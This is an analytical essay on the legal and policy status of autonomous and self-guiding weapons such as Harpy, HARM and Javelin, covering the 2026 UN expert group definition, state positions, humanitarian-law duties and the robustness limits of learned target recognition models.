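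This approach suits rules about carrying out an attack, because whoever plans the attack knows what they have chosen. But the group's report covers the whole life of a weapon, and the approach works badly for rules about design and testing. An engineer or lawyer who examines a missile years before its first use cannot know whether a future crew will pick a ship or a patch of sea. The safe course is to treat the missile as autonomous if any planned use would fall under the paragraph, but a government that wanted to avoid the extra work could reply that its crews will always choose a specific group. After a mistaken strike, the wreckage would be the same either way, so investigators would need the planning records to decide whether the attack fell under the paragraph.

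The exclusion also rests on the assumption that the weapon will attack the target people chose. If the Argentine pilots had picked out one ship, they had determined a specific target, and the exclusion would seem to apply even to the missiles that destroyed *Atlantic Conveyor*. The Pentagon's directive requires procedures to keep other objects out of the seeker's reach, but the wording that states debated on 31 August did not. That wording did refer to the target "to be engaged by the system", and a strict reader could say that a crew has not determined that target if the seeker may well engage something else.

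Brazil's delegate raised part of this problem, noting that a loitering munition might search for one specific target for hours or even days while circumstances changed, whereas today's fire-and-forget weapons fly only briefly. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if personnel also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The definition would then have covered a Harpy that planners had sent to wait for one known battery. Switzerland supported the proposal, and Norway and Peru showed interest. The chair did not mention it when explaining the near-final text on 4 September.

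### What governments said about the exclusion

In the debate on 31 August, the United States, France, Italy and Türkiye all commented on the exclusion, but none discussed the case of one missile that falls both inside and outside it.

The United States was mainly concerned with people who set the criteria a weapon uses to choose targets. It argued that the draft's reference to determining a set of potential targets already covered this, so the words "or characteristics thereof" were unnecessary. On that view, as under the chair's later explanation, Harpy still fits the description even though people write its signature list. The American delegate also thought "specific" before "group of targets" was redundant, but was willing to accept it.

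France came closest to a test of capability. Its delegate said that the paragraph will still cover a system if people set some characteristics in advance, provided the system then identifies targets with some autonomy. If a human does the targeting, the paragraph does not cover the system and ordinary humanitarian law applies. According to another United Nations (2026) transcript, France said on 3 September that it could live with the revised draft as a whole, although the chair was still working on paragraph 25.

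Italy endorsed the exclusion because it limits the description to cases where operators do not intervene in defining the object of the attack. Taken alone, this reason might exclude a weapon whose operators had defined only a class of target. But Italy also said that a system should still count if it needs an operator to enter parameters at the start, which suggests that such a weapon would count. It wanted later negotiations to decide whether to exclude particular types of weapon.

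Türkiye defended the exclusion most firmly and would discuss drafting changes only if it survived in full. On 4 September, after the chair's explanation, its delegate said the statement would not be about paragraph 25, but then recorded that Türkiye regards the characterisation as descriptive and open to later revision. The delegate added that the report's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is one of Harpy's foreign users, so it has a practical interest in how broadly others read the text.

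Israel, where IAI makes Harpy, suggested that the paragraph include cases in which a human selects the characteristics of potential targets and the system then identifies, selects and engages one. That wording would seem to cover Harpy. But Israel also wanted to define these weapons by what they are "designed to" do, and to add "with lethal force". A government could then have argued that Harpy falls outside the definition because it is designed to destroy radars. The chair's explanation ruled out the test of design, and subparagraph (b) makes it hard to exclude a weapon on the grounds that its targets are objects.

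The group left the next step to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states there reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

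## Why did states accept weapons that finish an attack alone?

Militaries bought self-guiding weapons because they protected crews, reached further and let one launcher attack several targets. These advantages don't explain why other governments and the Red Cross mostly did not try to restrict the weapons, since states banned poison gas shells even though those also protect the crews that fire them.

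Five grounds can justify accepting these weapons: a person chose the specific target; the weapon attacks only a narrow class of objects that are military by nature; its search is short and covers a limited area; testing shows how it will behave; and the people who plan the attack keep their legal duties. Nobody seems to have set these out together when HARM or Harpy entered service. They come mostly from the recent debate on autonomous weapons, often from people who want to turn them into binding limits, so they are a later reconstruction rather than a record of what defence ministries thought in the 1980s.

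| Ground | Javelin, locked on to a tank before launch | HARM fired at an expected radar | Harpy searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose the specific target | Yes | Only if the crew fired at a known radar | No |
| The target class is narrow and military by nature | Yes | Depends on the signature list | Depends on the signature list |
| Time and area are limited | Seconds, one vehicle | Minutes, around one site | Six to nine hours, over an area that planners set |
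| Behaviour is predictable from testing | Largely | The seeker's response is, what it will meet is less so | The seeker's response is, what it will meet is much less so |
| Legal duties stay with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the law asks of an attacker

Most of these reasons matter because of three duties in international humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains their standard wording, and states that have not joined the treaty accept much of it as customary law.

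Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, but destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because this test depends on expectations, a bad outcome alone does not make an attack unlawful.

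Precaution is the most practical of the three. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A Harpy crew cannot cancel or suspend the attack after launch.

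### A person chose the target

Norway's delegate told the UN expert group in August 2026 that fire-and-forget weapons raise no particular concern about human control. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* argues for a stricter standard of human control, in which a person assesses each target in real time as a "firewall" for compliance with the law.

For a Javelin, this reason covers most of what the other four cover. The gunner can see that the vehicle is a tank and can wait if people are standing next to it. The missile then arrives within seconds, before much can change.

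Whether the gunner sees the target before firing matters more than whether the gunner chooses it. A ship's crew that fires using an hour-old radar report has also chosen a target, but may know almost nothing about what is near it now. The case for accepting a missile that locks on after launch is therefore weaker, even when the crew means to hit one particular ship.

Harpy fails that test altogether because no one on the launching side looks at the target radar before the weapon dives, so if Harpy is acceptable, it must be for other reasons.

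### Targets that are military by nature

The best of those reasons is that Harpy attacks radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that objects such as tanks, warships and military radars are much less likely to be misidentified than objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon with the bus on its target list could strike after the soldiers had left, whereas a tank is very unlikely to stop being a military object.

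The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That limit appeared in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's December working draft, but not in the draft report that states considered the following summer, and the ICRC asked them to restore it. Because the ICRC is arguing for this limit, its paper supports Harpy only as far as Harpy meets it.

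How narrow the class of targets is depends on the planners' list of radars. A list of radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles contains almost nothing that a civilian would own. Radars that search for aircraft are harder to separate, because civilian airports need them too. Airport surveillance radars usually transmit between 2.7 and 2.9 gigahertz, close to the frequencies of some military search radars, so a loosely drawn entry for search radars might match the local airport's radar.

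An airport radar can become a military objective. If its operators pass what it detects to an air-defence network, an attacker may be entitled to destroy it, provided the harm to civilians would not be excessive. When they stop, it becomes a civilian object again. The radar emits the same pulses in both cases, so a seeker that identifies targets by their signature could not distinguish between them.

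Military radars can also have civilians around them. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, report that Azerbaijan used loitering munitions in 2020 to destroy an Armenian S-300, a long-range anti-aircraft missile system, in the village of Shushikend. The S-300 was plainly military by nature, but identifying it as such would not reveal who was in the nearest house. Restricting a weapon to one class of target therefore helps with distinction but does very little for proportionality.

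Better sensors may even make proportionality harder to assess. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* points out that as sensors get better at recognising military vehicles and radars, defenders have more reason to move them into cluttered places such as towns. The law requires defenders to keep military objectives away from civilians where feasible, but if they don't, an attacker must still weigh the expected harm to those civilians.

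### Hours instead of seconds

The UN expert group concluded in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The reason for limiting duration and scope is that more can happen that the planners did not expect over a longer time and a larger area.

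*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* makes this one of its main objections to the newer weapons. The anti-personnel and anti-armour types in its survey have ranges of up to 50 kilometres, so a strike could fall anywhere within that radius, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, or roughly five times the size of Greater London. This is a fair description of what a careless planner could allow, but it overstates the problem for a weapon confined to a small search area, because its range only determines how far away that area can be.

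This justification is hard to apply because nobody has specified how long the time limit can be, so nine hours and nine days would both qualify. Harpy fits it poorly but does not clearly fall outside it. How poorly it fits depends on whether a proportionality judgement made at launch can still be valid when the weapon dives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon searches for nine hours over a district where one listed radar stands beside a market. The market is open for two of those hours, and the radar is equally likely to come on at any moment. Planners expect a strike to cause ten civilian casualties while the market is open and none while it is closed, so the average over the flight is 10 × 2/9, or about 2.2. The law sets no figures, but a commander who would accept up to five casualties to destroy this radar could approve the launch on that average. However, a strike would have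 a 2 in 9 chance of falling in market hours, when the same commander would have called it off because the expected casualties exceed five.

Whether that launch is lawful depends on what counts as the attack. If the launch is the attack, a lawyer could defend relying on the average. If the attack is the dive, nobody makes a judgement at the time, and planners can only compensate by judging the worst hour they can foresee. They would then have to end the search before the market opened, or leave the district out. The second reading seems safer and fits better with how *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* describes these assessments, as "context-dependent and time-bound". Under either reading, a judgement can hold for hours over open sea or empty desert, but is much less likely to do so over a town.

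Planners cannot foresee every change. If refugees stop beside the radar in the seventh hour, the planners may have done nothing wrong, because their legal responsibility depends on what they could reasonably have known. The duty to cancel an attack does not protect the refugees either, because it applies when a problem becomes apparent, and nobody using Harpy would see the problem. Barrie and colleagues treat the ability to abort when civilian harm would be disproportionate as part of what makes a weapon autonomous. Harpy lacks this ability. According to what IAI has published, it breaks off an attack only when the radar goes silent.

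It would be odd if an attacker could escape a duty by choosing a weapon that detects less, and the rule on choosing weapons partly prevents this. IAI also sells Harop, whose operator can watch the target and abort the attack. A military that owns both and sends Harpy over a town should be able to explain why Harop was unsuitable. Heavy jamming might be a good reason, but convenience would not.

### Testing and legal review

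States have a procedure, called a legal weapons review, for deciding whether a new weapon is acceptable. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine, when it develops or acquires a weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

A weapon fails legal review outright if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Harpy would probably pass, because a commander can send it to a place where the only radars on its target list belong to the enemy and no civilians live nearby. Reviewers could attach conditions, such as a ban on using it over cities. The commander must still judge whether each attack is proportionate, because reviewers cannot assess an attack that no one has planned yet.

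Of the countries reported to have bought Harpy, China, South Korea and Chile are parties to the Protocol, while India and Türkiye are not. Israel, where IAI makes Harpy, and the United States are not parties either, though the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the buyers considered what might change during Harpy's nine hours in the air.

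A review depends on the evidence behind it. In its paper, the ICRC calls for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. An older seeker is easier to test because engineers wrote its rules and can play it thousands of recorded or simulated signals to see which ones it accepts. The same signal should produce the same response every time.

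Live firings provide limited evidence of how often these weapons strike the wrong target. The US Navy fired eight missiles in its tests of the updated AARGM, HARM's successor. Even if all eight had struck the right target, the result would have been consistent with an error rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 firings without a mistake, which no one is going to fund, so confidence in these weapons rests largely on laboratory work and simulation.

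Laboratory tests also can't show who will switch on a radar on a given day. When a HARM hit an American B-52 in 1991, the seeker may have worked exactly as it had in testing. "Predictable" can mean that a known signal produces a known response, or that the people launching the weapon know roughly what it will strike. The two meanings are nearly the same for a gunner looking at a tank. Harpy is predictable in the first sense, but how predictable it is in the second depends on how well its planners know the area.

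### Who answers for the attack

Bode (2023) points out in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* that humanitarian law binds people and that the duty to comply does not pass to the machine. Even if a weapon applies force without anyone assessing the target beforehand, a human in command must still bear responsibility.

This is correct, but it is true of every possible weapon, including a landmine, so it can't be a reason for accepting one weapon in the table and rejecting another. It identifies who is responsible for an attack, but not whether that person knew enough to justify it. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished, because a planner who made a reasonable judgement on the facts at six in the morning has probably committed no crime if civilians die at three in the afternoon.

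Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, the political scientists who wrote the loitering munitions survey, had earlier studied air-defence systems. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) found that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for failures in how others designed the system and how the military runs it. With Harpy, a technician might be blamed for loading a signature list that someone else had drawn too broadly.

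### The cluster munitions exemption

Governments have once written a weapon that finds its own target into a treaty as an exception. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans bombs, shells and rockets that scatter small explosive submunitions. More than 100 states have joined. Article 2, which defines a cluster munition, leaves out any munition that meets all of these criteria:

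- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails

Two artillery shells for attacking armour, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish Bonus, release two sensor-fuzed submunitions each and fall within the exemption. The American bomb that releases forty Skeets does not, because it carries too many. (The United States has not joined the convention.)

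A gun crew firing an exempt shell chooses the area to attack, and each submunition selects a vehicle within it. The states that banned cluster munitions agreed to allow these shells. Their decision is the best evidence that governments have knowingly accepted a weapon that selects individual targets within a class.

The exemption is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. Under Article 2, the criteria are meant to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions, the harms that had led governments to negotiate. None of the criteria requires a person to choose the target, or even requires the target to be military, since "a single target object" would cover a civilian lorry. The exemption takes these shells out of one ban but leaves the rest of humanitarian law in place, so anyone firing one still has to consider what else is in the target area.

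The convention doesn't cover Harpy, which carries no submunitions, but Harpy would fit its exemption criteria fairly well. It has one warhead, it attacks one radar at a time, and the original version destroys itself if it finds no target. However, the criteria contain no time limit. The drafters had little need for one, because a sensor-fuzed submunition falls to the ground in well under a minute. The exemption was easy to accept because the search was very short and covered a small area, and neither would be true of a nine-hour search over a district.

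### Whether silence counts as acceptance

No treaty text covers most of these weapons, and states did not object to them. HARM and Harpy both date from the 1980s, long before diplomats took up human control. Bode and Watts trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to 2013 and a campaign group called Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. That same year, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold their first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014.

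The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Until about 2012, the circumstances hardly called for a reaction. Governments knew that HARM existed, but no one was asking them whether a missile should select which radar to attack. Much of the relevant information, such as signature lists and firing modes, was secret.

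On the other hand, states did object to some weapons that no person aims at a particular victim. They banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Bode suggests that both campaigns were partly about a lack of human control over specific decisions to use force. Governments that acted against mines but not anti-radiation missiles may have been drawing a sensible distinction, or they may simply have been responding to civilian injuries. Mines had injured a great many civilians, and there was no record of Harpy injuring any.

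The second explanation seems more likely. The United States objected to the upgrade of China's Harpys because it was worried about its own forces and Taiwan's. No rule prohibited the weapons, so they stayed lawful without anyone deciding to allow them.

### Practice as precedent

Bode thinks the silence still had consequences, because when militaries design, buy and use weapons in similar ways for decades, those ways come to seem normal and then appropriate. A standard of human control can form this way without anyone proposing it, and it may be a low one. This process is looser than the one in customary international law, where "state practice" creates a rule only if it is general and states accept it as law.

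The main evidence comes from air-defence systems, which at least 89 countries operate. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems and examined cases in which they had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Formally, people control what the systems target and where and when they operate, but as automation took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. They often had only seconds to decide and poorly understood how the computer had classified the aircraft on the screen.

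The Patriot is Bode and Watts's clearest example. They write that US law has required an affirmative human decision before such a system fires since 1987, but that nobody defined what that meant. John Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the US Army, wrote that the requirement is met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The army reviewed the system after its friendly-fire shootings in 2003 and found a "blind faith in technology", and some operating practices changed. Bode and Watts argue that no one then asked whether more automation was a good idea, and they call the result tacit acceptance of an unspoken norm.

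In Bode's account, diplomats then make this worse because they tend to ignore existing weapons or treat autonomous weapons as a problem for the future, and sometimes hold up existing systems as a gold standard of human control. All three habits protect the low standard from scrutiny. Meanwhile, official statements have become more demanding. In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a Dutch think tank, Bode writes that several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control as a principle. The worry is that governments will write "human control" into a treaty but take it to mean whatever their forces already do.

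This argument is persuasive about the Patriot, but it applies less clearly to self-guiding missiles. In air defence, the failure was that people approved attacks they didn't understand, while a Harpy crew doesn't approve individual attacks. Bode and Watts list fire-and-forget missiles among the weapons that researchers still need to examine, so the argument is closer to a hypothesis for these missiles.

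Targets have certainly widened since Harpy. Of the 24 weapons in Bode and Watts's later report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 14 can attack people, and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. But makers also describe most of the newer weapons as needing a person's approval for each strike, while Harpy needed none. Judging by these descriptions, most makers have not followed any precedent Harpy set for leaving people out. In a 2023 article for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts write that some of these weapons seem to have a dormant ability to attack without approval, and that someone may eventually switch it on if no binding rule is made. They also doubt that an operator under stress will question what the weapon suggests.

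In at least one case, practice raised the standard for human control. The Royal Air Force added laser guidance to Brimstone for Afghanistan so that a person would mark each target. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that use steadily lowers expectations. Perhaps militaries ask for more human control when they fight among civilians and less when they expect columns of tanks, in which case the Brimstone example is less reassuring about a large war.

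### The record as a defence

The obvious reply to Bode and Watts is that armed forces have used these weapons for decades, mostly within the law, which is evidence that the control was good enough. Brazil's delegate made a similar argument in 2026, reasoning that fire-and-forget weapons should fall outside the new description because they have existed for so long. The "gold standard" view is implicitly the same argument.

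A weapon's age is poor evidence that it is acceptable, since landmines were also old when many states banned them. A long, documented record of use is better evidence, and for missiles that lock on before launch, that record is probably good enough. Soldiers have fired missiles like Javelin in large numbers, often in front of witnesses, and complaints have generally concerned the targets people chose.

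The record for anti-radiation missiles is long but incomplete. American and allied aircraft fired about 2,700 HARMs in the 1991 and 1999 campaigns, and two of the well-known mistakes happened then, a rate of about one in 1,350. That rate is a minimum because no one has published where the missiles landed when the expected radar never came on, and those are the shots that would test the argument.

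The public record contains no confirmed Harpy strike, so there is almost no evidence about the weapon's use. Its thirty years in storage don't show that it has been used lawfully or that it has caused harm, and neither Bode and Watts nor its defenders have a strike to cite.

The weapons with the best record therefore needed that record least, because a person had already looked at the target. States have now recognised this distinction in the report that the UN expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. Its description of the weapons it covers excludes those whose specific target people have determined, which is probably about as close to explicit acceptance as the Javelin will get. Harpy generally fits the description, but this has no legal effect so far. Türkiye, which uses Harpy, said that the agreed text creates no new obligations, according to the UN transcript. The New Indian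 Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states at the November review conference favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

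## How does learned target recognition differ from an older seeker?

Engineers wrote the rules by which a Harpy recognises a radar, and anyone with access to its signature list can read them. Learned target recognition replaces the list with a model trained on example data, usually labelled pictures. The model's rule is stored as numbers that nobody can read as a description of a tank. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) compared models with between 90 million and almost 1.9 billion of these numbers.

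A weapon with learned target recognition can search for things that emit no signal and that engineers would struggle to describe in a formula, such as a pickup truck with a gun on the back. Its mistakes are also harder to predict than those of an older seeker.

### From sensor to decision

A radar-homing seeker compares each signal with stored values, and early programs for recognising vehicles in radar images worked in much the same way. They relied on features that people had designed, such as a vehicle's shape or the pattern of its reflections, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). An engineer could explain why such a program had accepted an object, for example because it had the right length and its reflections were in the right places.

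To train a model instead, people collect pictures, draw a box around each object and label it. A program runs the model on a picture, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model gives roughly the right labels for the training pictures and, with luck, for new ones. Developers routinely use MS COCO, a civilian collection of 328,000 pictures with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes, including cars, people and apples (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*).

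Given a new picture, the trained model returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1, such as "tank, 0.87". Someone has to choose the minimum score at which the weapon treats an object as a target. A threshold of 0.8 would include this object, while 0.9 would exclude it. A lower threshold misses fewer targets but accepts more objects that aren't targets. Engineers face the same trade-off when they decide how broadly to define a radar's signature.

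A score of 0.87 for "tank" doesn't mean the object has an 87% chance of being a tank, partly because the score doesn't account for how many tanks are in the area. The model can also assign only the classes it was trained on, so it may label an unfamiliar farm machine as a tank with a fairly high score.

Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls Harpy predictable because it attacks only within an area and a range of radio frequencies that people have set, whereas he says more advanced machine learning makes a weapon's behaviour "non-deterministic". That term fits a weapon that keeps learning while in use, but Borsari knew of none on the battlefield. A model whose numbers stay fixed after training should produce the same output from exactly the same picture. But a camera in flight never takes exactly the same picture twice, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test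 & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that learned systems often react chaotically to small changes in input.

### Tracking and searching

Writers often use "AI targeting" for two different jobs, tracking and searching. In tracking, a person picks an object and the software follows it from one video frame to the next. This extends what a Javelin's seeker does after the gunner has locked it on to a vehicle. In searching, nobody has picked an object, and the model determines which objects in view belong to the target class, which is closer to what Harpy does.

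FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* describes both older seekers and learned target recognition for small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. FLIR sells software for both. Tracking modules that cost $100 or less typically follow a patch of contrast, and they easily lose the target when something passes in front of it or it turns sharply. FLIR's learned tracker uses the object's texture, shape and heat to find it again after it has been out of view. The company is also developing a version in which an operator marks any object during the flight and the tracker immediately learns its appearance. FLIR claims a much higher strike probability but publishes no hit rates in the paper, so the claim is only advertising for now.

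A learned tracker can still follow the wrong object. If the marked lorry drives under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the tracker may pick up the second, much as the Exocets of 1982 turned from one echo to another. But the wrong object is usually near the one the person chose, and the tracker never has to classify anything as a lorry.

In practice, a tracking weapon differs little from a searching one, because the same hardware can do both jobs. FLIR advertises that customers can switch from operator-assisted to fully autonomous missions by changing the software configuration. Someone examining such a drone from the outside probably couldn't tell which job it was set up to do.

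### Richer target classes

An older seeker can recognize only classes of target that a few measurements separate from everything else. Brimstone's radar could not tell one car from another. Learned models can make much finer distinctions. Van Woerden and colleagues tested models on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, including the Russian T-72 tank, the German Leopard 2 and a military truck. Their best general-purpose model identified 88.5% of the clear pictures correctly without having been trained on that collection.

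*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) goes further, with separate classes for metal and plastic tanks and for metal and plastic missile vehicles. Its 3,726 samples combine infrared images with others that record polarisation and several bands of light. A seeker that could reliably tell metal from plastic might not attack a plastic decoy. A rule about size and outline could hardly do the same, since a good decoy matches the real vehicle in both.

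Some recent models don't need a fixed list of classes. YOLO-World, one of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, lets users describe classes in words. In principle, a planner could type "fuel lorry" an hour before launch, whereas a Harpy's planners can only list radars whose signals they have on file. But nobody would have tested how well the model recognised fuel lorries in the district where the weapon was sent.

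Borsari expects militaries to be more cautious than this. He thinks they will mostly reserve learned targeting for cases where training data are plentiful and military objects are easy to distinguish from civilian ones, such as attacks on air defences. If he is right, the richer target classes will matter less than they could, because the new seekers will look for much the same targets as the old ones.

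### Failures that nobody can list

Engineers usually test a rule-based system part by part, listing how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* why this works badly for a learned model. Nobody has written down the boundary between "tank" and "not a tank", so testers have no rules to go through and can only try the model on a limited set of pictures.

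Learned target recognition has far more possible inputs than an older radar seeker. Testing a radar seeker on every combination of 1,000 frequencies, 100 pulse lengths and 1,000 pulse rates would take 100 million signals, which a simulator can get through. The number of possible colour pictures measuring 640 by 640 pixels, the size Liezenga and colleagues used, has almost three million digits. Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that matter.

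Alblas and colleagues tried to make testing easier with software that sorts a model's test pictures into groups and describes what each group has in common. It worked fairly well on photographs of dogs. The model being tested identified the breed correctly in 90% of the photographs, but in only 71% of a small group with blurring and cluttered backgrounds, a weakness testers would want to find. However, more than half of the photographs didn't fit into any group. On military vehicles filmed in Ukraine, the groups largely matched the three videos that the pictures came from, so testers would have learned little beyond which video each picture came from. Alblas and colleagues think such tools could speed up testing in future but don't yet justify automating it.

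A model can also identify a vehicle correctly by relying on its surroundings. In the 1990s, American researchers released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which became the standard test in its field. Recent models score close to 99% on it. But the vehicles sat in the middle of the picture, on grass, and most of the public images came from one location. Liu and colleagues therefore consider the test too easy, partly because a model can pick up clues from the background. A model with a high score might still fail to recognise the same vehicles elsewhere.

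### Scores outside the training conditions

Several recent studies measure how much recognition worsens when images differ from the training data. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged vehicles of the same types. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tested an infrared detector on drone footage from new places. Both teams work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation whose staff also led most of the other studies of military vehicles discussed here. The public evidence therefore comes from a fairly narrow group.

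Detection studies usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes fit. It is not the percentage of correct answers, and scores from different test sets are not comparable.

| Study | What the model had to recognise | Score in familiar conditions | Score in changed conditions |
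|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Seven types of military vehicle, mostly close up | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP with camouflage |
| Alblas and colleagues | Military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine | Not measured | 81%, 45% and 88% correct |
| Liezenga and colleagues | People and vehicles at two military sites | Not measured | 29.3 mAP for the best model |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images | 96.4% correct | 19.5% correct in new surroundings |
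| Eker and colleagues | Civilian vehicles in infrared, from drones | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 and 25.6 mAP in two new settings |

Stein and colleagues had only 360 training photographs of 15 vehicle types, and their camouflaged test set had 303 photographs. The camouflaged vehicles generally stayed visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. Six of the seven types have a similar layout of hull, turret, barrel and tracks. Adding computer-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score from 56.8 to 69.9, which recovered a little under half of the loss from camouflage. This was a useful gain that required no new photographs. But developers can only add changes they have thought of, and an enemy can try others.

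Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, with no extra training, on 289 pictures cropped from public videos. The video on which it scored 45% was of poor quality. Testers who had only the other two videos would have expected a score of about 85% on this one.

Liezenga and colleagues set a task that was easier in one way, because the models only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a van. They tested eight families of detectors on new, private footage from France and Norway, which none of the models could have been trained on. For objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels in the aerial footage, none of the detectors reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

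These scores illustrate the danger of putting a free civilian model in a weapon, but they understate what a weapon maker could achieve. Nobody had trained the models on military pictures, and some detections scored badly only because the box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on pictures from the military setting is still crucial.

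Surroundings can affect recognition as much as the vehicles do. The 96.4% in the table comes from a model that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same mix of scenes. They then trained a second version on vehicles on sand and bare soil, and tested it on the same types of vehicle in a city, a factory and woodland. In woodland it got 2.7% right, barely better than the 2.5% expected from guessing at random among 40 types. The second version also had less training data, which explains some of the fall, but probably not much, because the same kind of model still scored 89.2% after a similar cut in training data when the only other change was the radar's frequency band.

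Eker and colleagues found that adding real infrared pictures from each new setting raised their scores from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. The lowest score came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, much lower than most of those in the training footage. An army could collect such pictures of its own roads and fields before a war, but it would have more trouble getting pictures of a vehicle that the enemy has just brought into service.

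Other research also finds that detectors do worse on unfamiliar data, though the size of the loss varies. A review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), finds this even in very large general-purpose models. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in vehicle types, road layouts, lighting and camera angle among the causes. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of detectors for landmines lying on the surface, every model did worse on unfamiliar data, but one model's score fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. A large fall is therefore not inevitable, and the choice of model matters.

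Bad weather is partly a problem of visibility, which training can't fully solve. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added ten levels of simulated fog to footage of drones. In the thickest fog, where a human observer would also have struggled, their detector lost 96% of its clear-sky score. Training on foggy images helped at every fog level but lowered the clear-sky score by about 9%, and the detector's score still collapsed in the thickest fog.

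### A retrained model is a new seeker

Adding a radar to Harpy's target list mainly affects how the weapon responds to signals similar to that radar's. Retraining a model to recognise one more vehicle can change how it responds to every other vehicle, because all the classes share most of the model's parameters.

Van Woerden and colleagues' results show that testing a retrained model only on clear pictures can greatly overstate its improvement. They took a general-purpose model that identified 55.6% of clear pictures and retrained only its last stage on their military vehicles, which raised the figure to 88.0%. They also covered the pictures with simulated snow, in steps from none to complete. Averaged over those steps, the original model kept 54% of its clear-picture accuracy and the retrained one kept 36%, which works out to average accuracies of about 30% and 32%. Retraining therefore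 gained 32 percentage points on clear pictures but only about 2 in snow.

Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs. One model's score on military footage from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. If a manufacturer sent out such a change as a routine software update, the crew would have a seeker with different strengths and weaknesses, even though the launcher and product name stayed the same.

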